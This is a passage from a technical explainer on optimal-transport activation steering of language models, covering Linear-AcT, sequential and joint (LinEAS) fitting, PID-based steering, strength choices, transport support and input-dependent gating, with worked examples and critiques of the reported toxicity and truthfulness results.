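Linear-AcT fits each unit's map from that unit's own source and target activations. But a model has dozens of layers, and each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before. Once a map changes layer 1's activations, layer 2 receives different inputs than it did when the researchers recorded its activations on the example sentences. A layer 2 map fitted to those recordings is therefore based on activations that no longer occur.

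### Why separate fits overshoot

Take a network with one unit per layer, in which layer 2 triples whatever layer 1 sends it.

| Examples | Layer 1 | Layer 2, unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 3, 6 |
| Target | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 9, 12 |

When each layer is fitted alone, the best map in layer 1 adds 2 and the best map in layer 2 adds 6. With both switched on, the layer 1 map turns the source into 2, 3 and 4, which layer 2 triples to 6, 9 and 12, already the target values. The layer 2 map still adds 6, producing 12, 15 and 18.

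More layers make this worse. If ten layers each pass on their input unchanged, ten separately fitted maps apply the same correction ten times. Lowering the strength can compensate. At $\lambda=0.5$, the two maps above move layer 2's activations exactly to the target, though layer 1's get only halfway. But the right strength then depends on how many layers the user steers, and transport was appealing because full strength should already be right.

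### Fitting one layer at a time

Rodríguez and colleagues avoid the double correction by fitting the layers in order, for both Mean-AcT and Linear-AcT:

1. Fit the maps in the first steered layer to the original activations.
2. Run the source sentences again with those maps switched on, and record what arrives at the next steered layer.
3. Fit that layer's maps to the new recordings.
4. Continue until every chosen layer has its maps.

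In the example, the second fit sees 6, 9 and 12 on both sides and leaves layer 2 alone.

Fitting the maps one layer at a time need not take much longer than fitting them all at once. A program can store every token's activations at the current layer, apply the new maps and continue from there. Sentence averages would not be enough, because attention in the next layer mixes activations across tokens. If the program restarted from the first layer each time, 52 steered layers would require running $1+2+\dots+52=1378$ segments of the network, compared with 52 in a single pass.

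Rodríguez and colleagues say that sequential fitting steers more effectively than simultaneous fitting. Their evidence is a toxicity test on the normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B. With simultaneous fitting, the classifier flagged 0.65% of continuations as toxic, and with sequential fitting 0.56%. Each run uses 1,000 prompts, so the difference is about one continuation per run. The sequential result varied by ±0.21 percentage points over five runs, more than twice the gap. If that figure is a standard deviation and the simultaneous runs varied as much, the standard error of the difference is

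$$0.21\times\sqrt{\tfrac15+\tfrac15}\approx0.13 ,$$

and the observed 0.09 is well within chance. The test doesn't establish that the order of fitting matters for toxicity.

Toxicity is also a poor measure of overshooting, because a model pushed well past the harmless distribution may write odd text without writing toxic text. Normalisation may limit the damage too by rescaling each block's input, which stops some of the excess from building up. The case for sequential fitting therefore rests mainly on the argument about inputs. That seems enough to prefer it, since sequential fitting takes little extra work.

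### Which samples pass through the maps

Oddly, the formal definition of the procedure, as printed, sends both the source and target samples through each layer's maps before fitting the next layer. Following it literally would move the target away from the source.

Suppose again that each layer passes on its input unchanged, and that the first map adds 2.5. The source now lands on the target, but the target samples have moved up by 2.5 as well, so the second layer finds the same gap and adds another 2.5. After 52 layers the activations have moved by 130. With a slope other than 1, each layer multiplies the remaining gap by $\omega$. For the slope of 0.571 in the earlier four-point example, the total movement approaches

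$$\frac{2.5}{1-0.571}\approx5.8 ,$$

more than twice the correct distance. For slopes above 1, the gap grows from layer to layer.

This is probably a notation error. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) restates the sequential procedure for Mean-AcT and steers only the source samples. The target then remains the unmodified model's activations on harmless text, a distribution that the later layers can handle. Implementations of the method should also steer only the source samples.

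Once deployed, the steered model also applies the maps to harmless text, so it is worth testing for side effects on that text. But harmless text shouldn't be used to redefine the target.

### Training all the maps together

Sequential fitting accounts for the maps upstream but not the layers downstream, so it optimizes each map's match at its own layer even when a slightly worse match there would allow a much better one later. *LinEAS* (linear end-to-end activation steering; Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), from the same group at Apple, therefore trains the maps of all layers at once.

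LinEAS keeps the same kind of map, with one slope and one offset per unit, and inserts the maps between the layers of a frozen model. If $f_\ell$ is the $\ell$-th stretch of the network and $T_\ell$ the set of maps after it, the steered model starts from the input $h_0=x$ and computes

$$h_\ell=T_\ell\big(f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big),\qquad \ell=1,\dots,L.$$

The last stretch of the network then turns $h_L$ into the output. Only the slopes and offsets can change. Their training loss adds up, over all steered layers and all units, the squared Wasserstein distance between steered source activations and untouched target activations. With $n$ examples on each side, sorting makes this easy to compute:

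$$\mathcal C=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{d_\ell}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(z_{\ell j}^{(i)}-b_{\ell j}^{(i)}\big)^2 .$$

Here $d_\ell$ is the number of units in layer $\ell$, $z_{\ell j}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest steered source value in unit $j$, and $b_{\ell j}^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest target value.

The derivative with respect to one steered value is $\tfrac2n\big(z_{\ell j}^{(i)}-b_{\ell j}^{(i)}\big)$, so reducing the loss moves each value towards the target value of the same rank. A small change to the maps usually leaves the ranking unchanged, in which case the loss is smooth. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, carries these derivatives back through the frozen layers. The gradient for the maps in layer 1 therefore includes terms from every later layer, and the fitted slopes and offsets balance the losses across layers.

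Like Linear-AcT, LinEAS compares the distributions one unit at a time. Its main experiments use only 32 sentences on each side, so it has even less data than Linear-AcT for a finer comparison.

The joint loss can still capture a difference between source and target activations that unit-by-unit fitting misses. Suppose layer 1 has two units. Two source sentences produce the activations $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and two target sentences produce $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$. Each unit takes the values 0 and 2 in both sets, so fitting each unit separately changes nothing. Layer 2 adds the two units together. Its outputs are 0 and 4 for the source sentences but 2 and 2 for the target sentences, a squared distance of 4.

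Now suppose that layer 2 has no correction of its own and that the maps in layer 1 have to deal with the mismatch. Let both pull their unit towards its mean of 1 with slope $\omega$. The source values in layer 1 become $1\pm\omega$ and their sums become $2\pm2\omega$, so the total loss is

$$2(1-\omega)^2+4\omega^2 .$$

It falls from 4 to a minimum of $4/3$ at $\omega=1/3$. Layer 1 now matches its target less well, but layer 2 matches much better. The correlation between the two units could not be seen in layer 1 but appeared as a difference in spread in layer 2. Each unit still has its own map, so the maps can only deal with the correlation crudely. Here they shrink both units without making them move in opposite directions.

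### What joint training costs

The training loop runs the target sentences through the unmodified model once and stores their activations. It has to run the source sentences through the steered model again at every step, because each update to the maps changes their activations. The released code does this, and for toxicity it uses plain stochastic gradient descent with 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and all 32 source sentences in each step.

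| Method | Time to fit with 32 examples per side |
|---|---|
| ITI-C | 4 seconds |
| Linear-AcT | 16 seconds |
| LinEAS | 564 seconds |
| Reinforcement learning | 5,940 seconds |

LinEAS thus takes about 35 times as long as Linear-AcT, though nine and a half minutes is still short compared with typical model training. The reinforcement-learning baseline takes about an hour and 40 minutes and has the advantage of learning from a toxicity classifier's scores, which the other methods don't use. These times come from the paper's first version. The final version, from October 2025, lists the reinforcement-learning baseline as LoFIT-RL, and that baseline's time may differ.

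The methods also differ in memory use. Linear-AcT needs no gradients, whereas backpropagation has to hold the intermediate results of the whole network in memory. For someone with a small graphics card, that could matter more than nine minutes. For images, the paper uses 1,000 steps, but according to the instructions that accompany the code, 50 steps at a higher learning rate already give good results for most styles.

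Too much training also does harm. On the language model Qwen2.5-7B, 100 steps reduced toxicity only mildly, while 10,000 steps gradually damaged the model's general abilities. This is probably due to overfitting, since maps trained on 32 sentences can learn quirks of the sample unrelated to toxicity. A closed-form fit to 32 sentences is also noisy, but it doesn't require the user to choose a number of steps.

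LinEAS usually steers more strongly than Linear-AcT from the same few examples and depends less on which layers the user chooses. The final version of *LinEAS* reports that the method cut toxic continuations on Qwen2.5-7B from 3.92% to 1.95%, compared with 2.72% for Linear-AcT. Whereas the sequential-fitting test changed only the order of the closed-form fits, LinEAS has a different objective and takes a thousand gradient steps, so its gain doesn't show how much of Linear-AcT's shortfall comes from ignoring later layers.

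Training passes only source sentences through the maps, so the loss doesn't penalise changes to other text, however long training runs. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) trained the LinEAS maps together with a steering strength that varies with the input. With the source loss alone, the learned strength was close to 1 for every input, and the method reduced to ordinary LinEAS. The paper therefore added a second loss that penalises changes to the original activations. This loss can compare each steered activation directly with its unsteered version, so it doesn't need to match distributions.

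### Leaving most units alone

Linear-AcT changes practically every unit in the layers it steers, since two finite samples almost never have exactly the same mean and spread. Many of those small differences are noise. LinEAS can remove them during training by adding a penalty for every departure from the identity map, which has slope 1 and offset 0:

$$\mathcal R=\sum_\ell\Big[\rho_1\big(\lVert\omega_\ell-\mathbf 1\rVert_1+\lVert\beta_\ell\rVert_1\big)+\rho_2\sqrt{d_\ell}\,\big(\lVert\omega_\ell-\mathbf 1\rVert_2+\lVert\beta_\ell\rVert_2\big)\Big].$$

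Here $\omega_\ell$ and $\beta_\ell$ collect a layer's slopes and offsets, and $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. Training minimises $\mathcal C+\gamma\mathcal R$, where $\gamma$ weights the penalty. This penalty is a sparse group lasso. The $\rho_1$ term sums absolute values and pushes individual slopes and offsets back to their neutral values. The $\rho_2$ term treats all the slopes in a layer as one group and all the offsets as another, and can return a whole group to its neutral values. The factor $\sqrt{d_\ell}$ makes layers of different widths comparable.

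With such a penalty, ordinary gradient descent rarely sets a parameter to exactly zero. The slope of an absolute value jumps between $-1$ and $1$ at zero, so the parameter keeps moving back and forth across zero. LinEAS therefore uses a proximal method, which takes a gradient step on the Wasserstein loss and then applies the penalty in a separate step that can set parameters to exactly zero.

For this penalty the proximal step has two parts. Let $u$ be the vector of a layer's slopes minus 1, and let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be thresholds equal to the step size times the corresponding penalty weights. Each entry moves towards zero by $s_1$, stopping if it gets there, and then the whole vector shrinks:

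$$v_j=\operatorname{sign}(u_j)\max(|u_j|-s_1,0),\qquad u\leftarrow\max\Big(1-\frac{s_2}{\lVert v\rVert_2},\,0\Big)\,v .$$

If $v$ is already zero, it stays there.

Take a layer with four units, $s_1=0.04$ and $s_2=0.10$.

| Stage | Strongly steered layer | Weakly steered layer |
|---|---|---|
| After the gradient step | 0.30, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.08, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01 |
| After shrinking each entry | 0.26, 0, 0.01, 0 | 0.04, 0, 0.01, 0 |
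| After shrinking the group | 0.16, 0, 0.006, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first layer, two slopes return to 1. In the second layer all four do, although those of the first and third units still differed from 1 after the individual threshold. The offsets go through the same step separately, so a unit's slope may return to 1 while its offset stays nonzero.

Rodriguez, Klein and colleagues tested the penalty on toxicity with Qwen2.5-7B. They raised $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1, repeated the sweep with three random seeds, and counted a unit as steered if its slope or offset differed from the neutral value. Without the penalty, LinEAS steered nearly all units. With the penalty, after 1,000 training steps, they could steer only about 1% of units and get the same drop in toxicity, while Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU both improved. That is about 1,000 of this model's 100,000 units, so the intervention consists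 of about 2,000 numbers and a list of positions. They reached similar conclusions with more training sentences.

This is good evidence that most of the maps are unnecessary, but the other 99% of units may still contribute to toxicity. A change to one unit spreads through later layers, and joint training chooses the 1% partly for its effect on units that have no map. This selection would be harder under sequential fitting, which ignores improvements in later layers when it fits a map in an early one.

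The lasso also selects units differently from Det and AURA, which choose expert units by how well they detect a concept. A unit may detect toxicity reliably without influencing the next word. The lasso keeps a unit only if steering it reduces the loss by more than it adds to the penalty, which is closer to what matters for control. However, this selection still depends on the Wasserstein loss rather than directly on the generated text. With enough weight on the group penalty, the remaining units are concentrated in a few layers. Sparser maps for two concepts also combine somewhat better.

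### Layers as time steps

Steering across layers resembles controlling a thermostat or autopilot, because each correction changes the state that the next one acts on. Nguyen and colleagues apply control engineering methods to steering by treating the layer number as time. The state is the activation vector, the setpoint is the average activation on target examples, and the error $r(k)$ at layer $k$ is the target mean minus the current source mean.

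Mean-AcT adds a multiple of this error, $K_p\,r(k)$. In control theory, this is a proportional controller, and its best-known weakness is that a persistent disturbance can leave a lasting error. Here, the disturbance is the effect of each layer that moves the source and target means apart again.

A one-dimensional version shows the effect. Let the error begin at 4, let each layer add 1 to it, and let the controller remove half of the error it finds:

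$$e_{k+1}=e_k-0.5\,e_k+1 .$$

The errors are 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on, approaching 2 instead of 0. At 2, the controller removes exactly as much error as the next layer adds.

The standard remedy is a PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. In discrete form, the steering vector becomes

$$u(k)=K_p\,r(k)+K_i\sum_{j\le k}r(j)+K_d\big(r(k)-r(k-1)\big).$$

The integral term adds up the errors so far and keeps adjusting the correction until that sum stops changing. With $K_i=0.25$ in the example, the errors are 4, 2, 0.5, −0.4, −0.7, −0.7, −0.5, and then move back towards 0. This removes the lasting error, but the activations overshoot first. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, which reduces the overshoot in a well-tuned controller.

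Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering leaves a lasting error under a persistent disturbance. They also measured how much of the initial mean error remained at each layer in a randomly initialised 150-layer Llama 3 network and in the trained model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Under proportional steering, the remaining error levelled off above zero. Adding the integral term brought it close to zero, but only after it had dropped well below zero. Adding the derivative term as well made that drop much smaller. These results agree with the theory, though they cover only one direction of activation space.

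The lasting error is also less serious than it sounds, because it is measured as the activations arrive at a layer, before that layer's correction. At full strength, Mean-AcT has $K_p=1$ and moves the source mean exactly onto the target mean in every steered layer, at least for the sentences used in the fit. In the example, each layer reintroduces an error of 1, and the next correction removes all of it. A controller with an integral term would eventually push the activations 1 past the target in each layer, so that they drift back to it by the next. This overshoot may help after the last steered layer, where no further correction follows. In earlier layers, however, it places activations beyond the target, which transport was meant to avoid.

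According to Nguyen and colleagues, PID Steering consistently outperforms existing methods in tests of toxicity, image style and jailbreaking (getting a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse). The tests include language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and diffusion models with 3.5 to 12 billion. PID-AcT, the version built on Mean-AcT, still adds the same vector to every input at a given layer, so, like any mean shift, it can't correct a difference in spread. It also has three gains to set, while Linear-AcT at full strength has none.

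A PID controller knows only the errors it has already seen. Linear optimal control uses a model of the layers ahead as well. It approximates each layer by a linear function and looks for the corrections that minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared corrections. In one dimension, let layer $k$ turn the remaining error $e_k-u_k$ into $e_{k+1}=a_k(e_k-u_k)$, let $q$ be the weight on the errors, and let $c$ be the weight on the corrections. The best correction is proportional to the current error:

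$$u_k=K_k e_k,\qquad K_k=\frac{a_k^2\,p_{k+1}}{c+a_k^2\,p_{k+1}},\qquad p_k=q+cK_k .$$

The number $p_k$ measures how much an error at layer $k$ will eventually matter. It equals $q$ at the last layer and is computed backwards from there. If $c$ and $p_{k+1}$ are both 1 and the layer triples errors, the controller removes 90% of the error. If the layer halves errors, the controller removes only 20%, because the network itself will remove much of the rest. A squared-distance transport cost doesn't account for whether the network amplifies or shrinks errors.

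Like LinEAS, this approach takes later layers into account, but it replaces a thousand gradient steps with a single backward recursion. Its drawback is the linear approximation. For a layer with 2,304 units, $a_k$ becomes a matrix with about 5.3 million entries, compared with 4,608 numbers for the layer's Linear-AcT maps. The approximation is also accurate only near the activations where it was computed, and strong steering moves away from those.

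The comparison with Linear-AcT is closest when the controller responds to each input's own error and not to an average. If $x^*$ is the desired activation, the steered value is

$$x+K(x^*-x)=(1-K)x+Kx^* ,$$

which is again an affine map, now with slope $1-K$. In one dimension that slope lies between 0 and 1, so the controller pulls all inputs towards a single point. A gain of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the original spread, however varied the target activations are. Linear-AcT chooses its slope to reproduce that variety, and will stretch the source if the target is wider.

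## How strongly and on which inputs the map acts

A fitted map assigns each activation a target. The user has to decide how far to move activations towards their targets, and whether to do so for every input.

### Moving part of the way

The partial move used earlier works for any transport map $T$, not only an affine one. Rodríguez and colleagues write it as

$$T(a,\lambda)=(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,T(a).$$

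They credit this kind of interpolation to the mathematician Robert McCann, who outlined it in 1997. It moves the samples instead of mixing the two distributions. For example, the halfway point between bell curves centred on 0 and 10 is a single bell curve centred on 5, whereas mixing the two in equal parts would produce two humps with a gap between them.

For Linear-AcT, the mean and the standard deviation both change in a straight line as $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1:

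$$m_\lambda=(1-\lambda)m_a+\lambda m_b,\qquad \sigma_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\sigma_a+\lambda r\sigma_b .$$

Here $r$ is again the correlation between the sorted samples, and it makes the final spread slightly too small. The table uses the earlier example, with source values $A=(0,1,2,5)$ and target values $B=(3,4,5,6)$. The target values have mean 4.5 and standard deviation 1.12.

| $\lambda$ | Where 0, 1, 2 and 5 go | Mean | Standard deviation | Squared distance to target |
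|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.68, 2.46, 3.25, 5.61 | 3.25 | 1.47 | 1.83 |
| 1 | 3.36, 3.93, 4.50, 6.21 | 4.50 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 | 5.04, 5.39, 5.75, 6.82 | 5.75 | 0.67 | 1.83 |

The last column is symmetric around $\lambda=1$ for a simple reason. Least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the source values, so the squared Wasserstein distance to the target splits into two parts,

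$$W_2^2=(1-\lambda)^2D^2+\sigma_b^2(1-r^2),$$

where $D^2$ is the average squared length of a full move, 6.89 in the example. Only the first part depends on $\lambda$. Going half as far again as the map prescribes is therefore exactly as bad as stopping halfway. The formula holds as long as the activations keep their order, which here means up to $\lambda\approx2.33$. At that strength all four values land on 7.83, and beyond it they come out in reverse.

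### The case for full strength

Rodríguez and colleagues regard $\lambda=1$ as the natural setting, one that spares the user a search. Their argument needs three premises:

1. At $\lambda=1$, the map carries the activations onto the target distribution.
2. The target examples show the behaviour the user wants, and to the degree the user wants it.
3. The model's behaviour follows from how its activations are distributed.

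The algebra supports the claim that the map reaches the target, apart from the small misfit in shape, but only for inputs that resemble the source examples. The map also moves inputs that already resemble the target. It sends the target mean $m_b$ to $m_b+\omega(m_b-m_a)$, which in the example changes 4.5 to 5.93, although 4.5 needed no change.

The target examples determine both which behaviour the map induces and how pronounced it is. If the example sentences mention football only in passing, a strength of 1 steers the model toward text that does the same, so someone who wants a match report has a reason to set the strength above 1.

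The step from activations to behaviour has the least support, because transport theory covers only the activations. Matching each unit separately can leave combinations of units wrong, and later layers depend on those combinations. The researchers also fit the maps on input text and then apply them to text the model generates. Theory about strength is scarce for other steering methods too. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how an additive coefficient changes the probability of a concept and the model's cross-entropy, and notes that earlier work on the question was mostly empirical. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether $\lambda=1$ is the right strength for the output.

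### What the number measures

Rodríguez and colleagues contrast their strength, which lies between 0 and 1, with the unbounded coefficients of additive methods. For a mean shift this contrast disappears. If $\delta=m_b-m_a$ and $T(a)=a+\delta$, then

$$(1-\lambda)a+\lambda(a+\delta)=a+\lambda\delta ,$$

which is ordinary additive steering. Nothing in either formula stops the user from entering 2. The value 1 has a meaning because $\delta$ is exactly as long as the gap between the means, so any additive method that uses the raw difference in means, such as CAA, has the same natural unit.

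ITI-C's coefficient is measured in standard deviations, so the right value depends on how many standard deviations separate the two sets in a given layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measures the strength of additive methods as a fraction of the activation vector's length, because vector lengths vary a lot with depth and between models. A strength of 0.5 can mean half the gap between the means in Linear-AcT, half a standard deviation in ITI-C, or half the length of the activation vector in that paper. The paper therefore treats Linear-AcT's strength as not directly comparable with its own.

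### The best strengths in practice

Rodríguez and colleagues report the best strength for each method in several types of layer: attention block outputs, feed-forward (MLP) block outputs, the normalisation layers after those blocks, and all normalisation layers together.

| Task and model | Layers | ActAdd | ITI-C | Mean-AcT | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma2-2B | Attention | 0.5 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
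| | Normalisation after blocks | 0.1 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| | MLP | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toxicity, Llama3-8B | Attention | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| | MLP | none | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma2-2B | Attention | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| | All normalisation | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| | Normalisation after blocks | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| | MLP | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Truthfulness, Llama3-8B | Attention | 0.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | All normalisation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
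| | MLP | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 24 entries in the transport columns, 22 are 1, while ITI-C's best value ranges from 1 to 13. This looks like strong support for the theory, though that depends on how the researchers chose the values.

The toxicity experiments used the strength $\lambda$ with the lowest toxicity among those that raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1. In Llama3-8B's MLP layers, Linear-AcT at 0.8 raised perplexity by 0.99, so the cap probably ruled out full strength. Even at 0.8, the model lost 3.4 points on MMLU. In Gemma2-2B's attention layers, Linear-AcT did best at full strength, which raised perplexity by only 0.23. If the sweep stopped at 1, as the definition of $\lambda$ suggests, this shows only that more steering was better up to that limit. In the same layers, ITI-C raised perplexity by 0.92 and reached slightly lower toxicity than Linear-AcT (0.74% against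 0.90%).

The truthfulness rows are even weaker evidence. For these, the researchers used the highest strength for ITI-C and ActAdd that kept MMLU no more than 0.1 points below the better transport method's score. They plot strength sweeps for those two baselines but not for the transport methods, so the transport strengths of 1 in these rows may be defaults rather than optimal values.

Experiments with $\lambda$ above 1 are more informative. In tests that steered Gemma2-2B to write about a given concept, Linear-AcT worked best near 1, as the theory predicts, but Mean-AcT worked best near 2.5. Rodríguez and colleagues attribute this to the mean shift being a poorer approximation of optimal transport. However, the distance between a shifted source and the target is also smallest at $\lambda=1$, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Mean-AcT therefore gave its best results in the text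 at a different strength from the one that best matches the activations, which counts against the third premise, at least for mean shifts.

Even with the strength fixed, the user must still choose which layers to steer. On TruthfulQA, unsteered Gemma2-2B ranked the true answer first for 21.1% of questions. Linear-AcT at full strength raised this to 26.0% when it steered all normalisation layers, but only to between 21.7% and 22.5% when it steered any of the other three layer types. ITI-C was less sensitive to the choice of layers on this test, scoring between 23.2% and 24.5% across all four types.

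A reasonable default strength is still useful because a poor choice can damage the model. With ITI-C, a poor choice more than halved Gemma2-2B's MMLU score in some layers, and the same happened on Llama3-8B. Some of ITI-C's "best" strengths also had little or no benefit. For toxicity in Gemma2-2B's MLP layers, its best strength of 1 gave a toxicity of 4.5%, slightly above the unsteered model's 4.2%. So $\lambda=1$ is a good starting point for a transport map, but the evidence that it is optimal covers fewer cases than the table suggests.

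### Limiting the map to familiar values

Rodríguez and colleagues call the range of values on which a map acts its transport support. By default, when they suppress a concept, it runs from the smallest to the largest source value:

$$a\mapsto\begin{cases}\omega a+\beta & \text{if } \min A\le a\le\max A,\\ a&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

When the aim is to induce a concept, they apply the map everywhere.

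A few hundred examples give little information about the tails of a distribution, so a line fitted to the middle may be badly wrong there. Restricting the map to the observed source range matters most, they note, when the source is narrower than the target. Reversing the earlier example shows why. With source values 3, 4, 5 and 6 and target values 0, 1, 2 and 5, the slope is 1.6 and the offset is $-5.2$. An input with the harmless value 0 would move to $-5.2$, far below anything in the target sample. With the support set to $[3,6]$, inputs of 0, 1 and 2 stay unchanged. The range therefore works as a crude toxicity detector for each unit, because a value that never occurred on toxic text probably needs no detoxifying.

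The researchers tested the default by steering Gemma2-2B away from toxicity with nine ranges. The narrowest covered the 40th to 60th percentile of the source values, and the widest was the whole line. The full observed range gave Linear-AcT its lowest toxicity within the same perplexity cap of 1, while the whole line raised perplexity further. This supports the default for toxicity on one model, though a stricter cap might have favoured a narrower range.

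The cut-off creates jumps at the edges of the range of $A$ that the averages don't show. In the example with $A=(0,1,2,5)$, an activation of 5 moves to 6.21, but one of 5.1 stays at 5.1. The two were 0.1 apart and end up 1.11 apart in the opposite order. At the lower edge, 0 moves to 3.36 while $-0.1$ stays put. A map that reverses the order of activations is no longer an optimal transport map, and a tiny difference in the input can now make a large difference in the output. Shifting every value above 5 by the same amount as 5 would remove the upper jump, so that 5.1 moves to 6.31, but the map would then again move values outside the range of $A$.

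Single tokens also fall outside the range more often than sentence averages do, because the researchers compute the range from those averages, and tokens vary more. A new sentence's average falls outside the range of $n$ earlier ones with probability $2/(n+1)$, or 0.4% for 500 sentences. As an extreme case, suppose that each sentence has 20 tokens and that a unit's activations on them are independent draws from one normal distribution. The standard deviation of the averages is then about 4.5 times smaller than that of the tokens, and the range of 500 averages typically contains only about half of all tokens. The range covers a larger share of real tokens, because activations within a sentence are correlated and sentences differ from one another. Still, "full transport" with this cut-off may leave many activations unchanged.

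*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) presents another transport-based method, which reduces steering gradually for unfamiliar prompts. It measures how unfamiliar a prompt's activation vector is compared with a reference set of prompts. Up to a chosen percentile of unfamiliarity, it steers at the normal strength. Above that, the strength falls linearly, reaching zero when the prompt is more unusual than every reference prompt. A separate factor weakens steering when the prompt already aligns with the desired behaviour. The decision whether to steer is based on the whole vector at the last prompt token, so it is the same for every unit.

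### A gate for each token

Unfamiliar inputs are only part of the problem, because the maps also move familiar text that is already harmless. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, first posted in December 2025 by researchers at Apple and the Autonomous University of Barcelona, adds a gate to an existing steering method. For a token's activation vector $t$ in a given layer,

$$T^{\text{gated}}(t)=\big(1-h(t)\big)\,t+h(t)\,T(t;\lambda),$$

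where $h(t)$ lies between 0 and 1. A value near 0 leaves the token alone, and a value near 1 applies the whole intervention.

The gate is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability. It distinguishes source examples from control examples, which the method should leave unchanged. The target examples are used only to fit the map. The control and target sets can come from the same kind of text if the target is broad, such as harmless text in general. They must differ if the target is narrow, such as refusals to answer, because otherwise the model would learn to refuse everything.

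To train the gate, the researchers average each example's activations over its tokens, since nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic. Before fitting a linear classifier, they reduce these averages to their five main directions of variation, because with 32 examples in each set and thousands of units, the classifier could separate the sets perfectly by fitting noise. At generation time, the gate requires $2d+2$ operations per token in a layer with $d$ units, or 4,610 for the 2,304 units of Gemma2-2B's residual stream.

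Because the gate scales the shift, $\lambda=1$ no longer guarantees full transport. If the gate gives toxic tokens an average value of 0.8, a mean shift at $\lambda=1$ closes only about 80% of the gap, so full transport needs a strength above 1. The researchers use $\lambda=2$ in some demonstrations. A useless classifier would give about 0.5 everywhere, which would steer every input at half strength.

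Gating also uses information that maps for single units don't use, because $h$ depends on all the units in the layer together. It provides some feedback between layers as well. Once earlier layers have pushed a token away from the toxic examples, later gates tend to score it as less toxic and steer it less, which should reduce the overshoot from fitting layers separately.

The main test used toxic prompts from the Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity dataset. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity without raising Wikipedia perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. They compared the gate with three other methods that adapt to the input. CAST switches steering on or off with a similarity threshold, MERA scales a shift by the distance to a classifier's boundary, and AlphaSteer learns a transformation with a constraint meant to preserve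 harmless inputs. The figures are percentages of toxic output.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |
| CAA | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAA, gated | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| ITI | 16.5 | 7.0 | 18.8 |
| ITI, gated | 11.8 | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| LinEAS | 9.8 | 6.5 | 15.6 |
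| LinEAS, gated | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |
| LinEAS, gate trained jointly (ReLU) | 5.2 | 1.6 | 12.9 |
| LinEAS, gate trained jointly (sigmoid) | 6.1 | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The gate lowered toxicity in all nine comparisons. Some of the gaps may be smaller than they look, because the methods weren't all compared at the same perplexity. On Gemma-2-2B, for example, ungated LinEAS has a perplexity of 14.8 and the gated version has 15.5. But the researchers also compare the methods across the full range of steering strengths, and find that gating improves the trade-off there too.

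On Qwen2.5-7B, the gated mean shift beat every version of LinEAS, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B it beat LinEAS without a gate. At least on these models, deciding when to steer can matter as much as the shape of the map. Training the gate and the maps together helped on Gemma-2-2B but not on the two Qwen models. One version of the joint method replaces the logistic curve with a ReLU, which has no upper bound, so this version can push activations past their transported values.

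A second experiment used bananas as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. The source set contained sentences about bananas, the target set contained refusals, and the control set contained similar sentences about other things. Given a fairy-tale opening about an old man in a forest, ungated LinEAS at $\lambda=1$ drifted to an ancient Chinese text, while gated LinEAS at $\lambda=2$ continued with the old man. On a prompt about a monkey that eats bananas, gated LinEAS wrote about apples and a pear. None of the printed continuations, gated or not, is a refusal. These few examples suggest that moving activations towards a target can remove the source behaviour without producing the target behaviour.

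The gate also works on images. With DMD2, a diffusion model that produces an image in one step, the researchers tried to blur images only if they contained a chosen object, such as a banana, castle or elephant. They fitted mean shifts from 32 prompts per object and tested each on 16 new prompts with the object and 16 without it. The shift alone blurred both groups about equally. With the gate, images of the object became much blurrier and the others changed less. But the gate usually did not isolate the object within an image, and it blurred the whole scene.

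*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes several other methods that vary the strength over time. Dynamic Activation Composition compares the next-token probabilities with and without a test intervention at each step, and steers weakly where the intervention makes little difference. Prefix Steering applies a constant strength to the first $k$ positions and none afterwards. With $k=1$, it steers only the last prompt token, so any later effect must come through attention to that token and the words that follow from it.

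### Detecting first, then moving

A gate scales an already fitted map. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, instead fit the map to the detector. (They are a different group from the one behind PID Steering.) Their method, RADIANT, works in a single layer, where a classifier for each attention head predicts whether the head's output is undesirable. If enough classifiers flag the text, RADIANT edits only the flagged heads.

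The classifiers minimise a smooth version of

$$\text{false-positive rate}+\alpha\times\text{false-negative rate},$$

so a larger $\alpha$ makes them miss fewer undesirable texts at the price of more false alarms.

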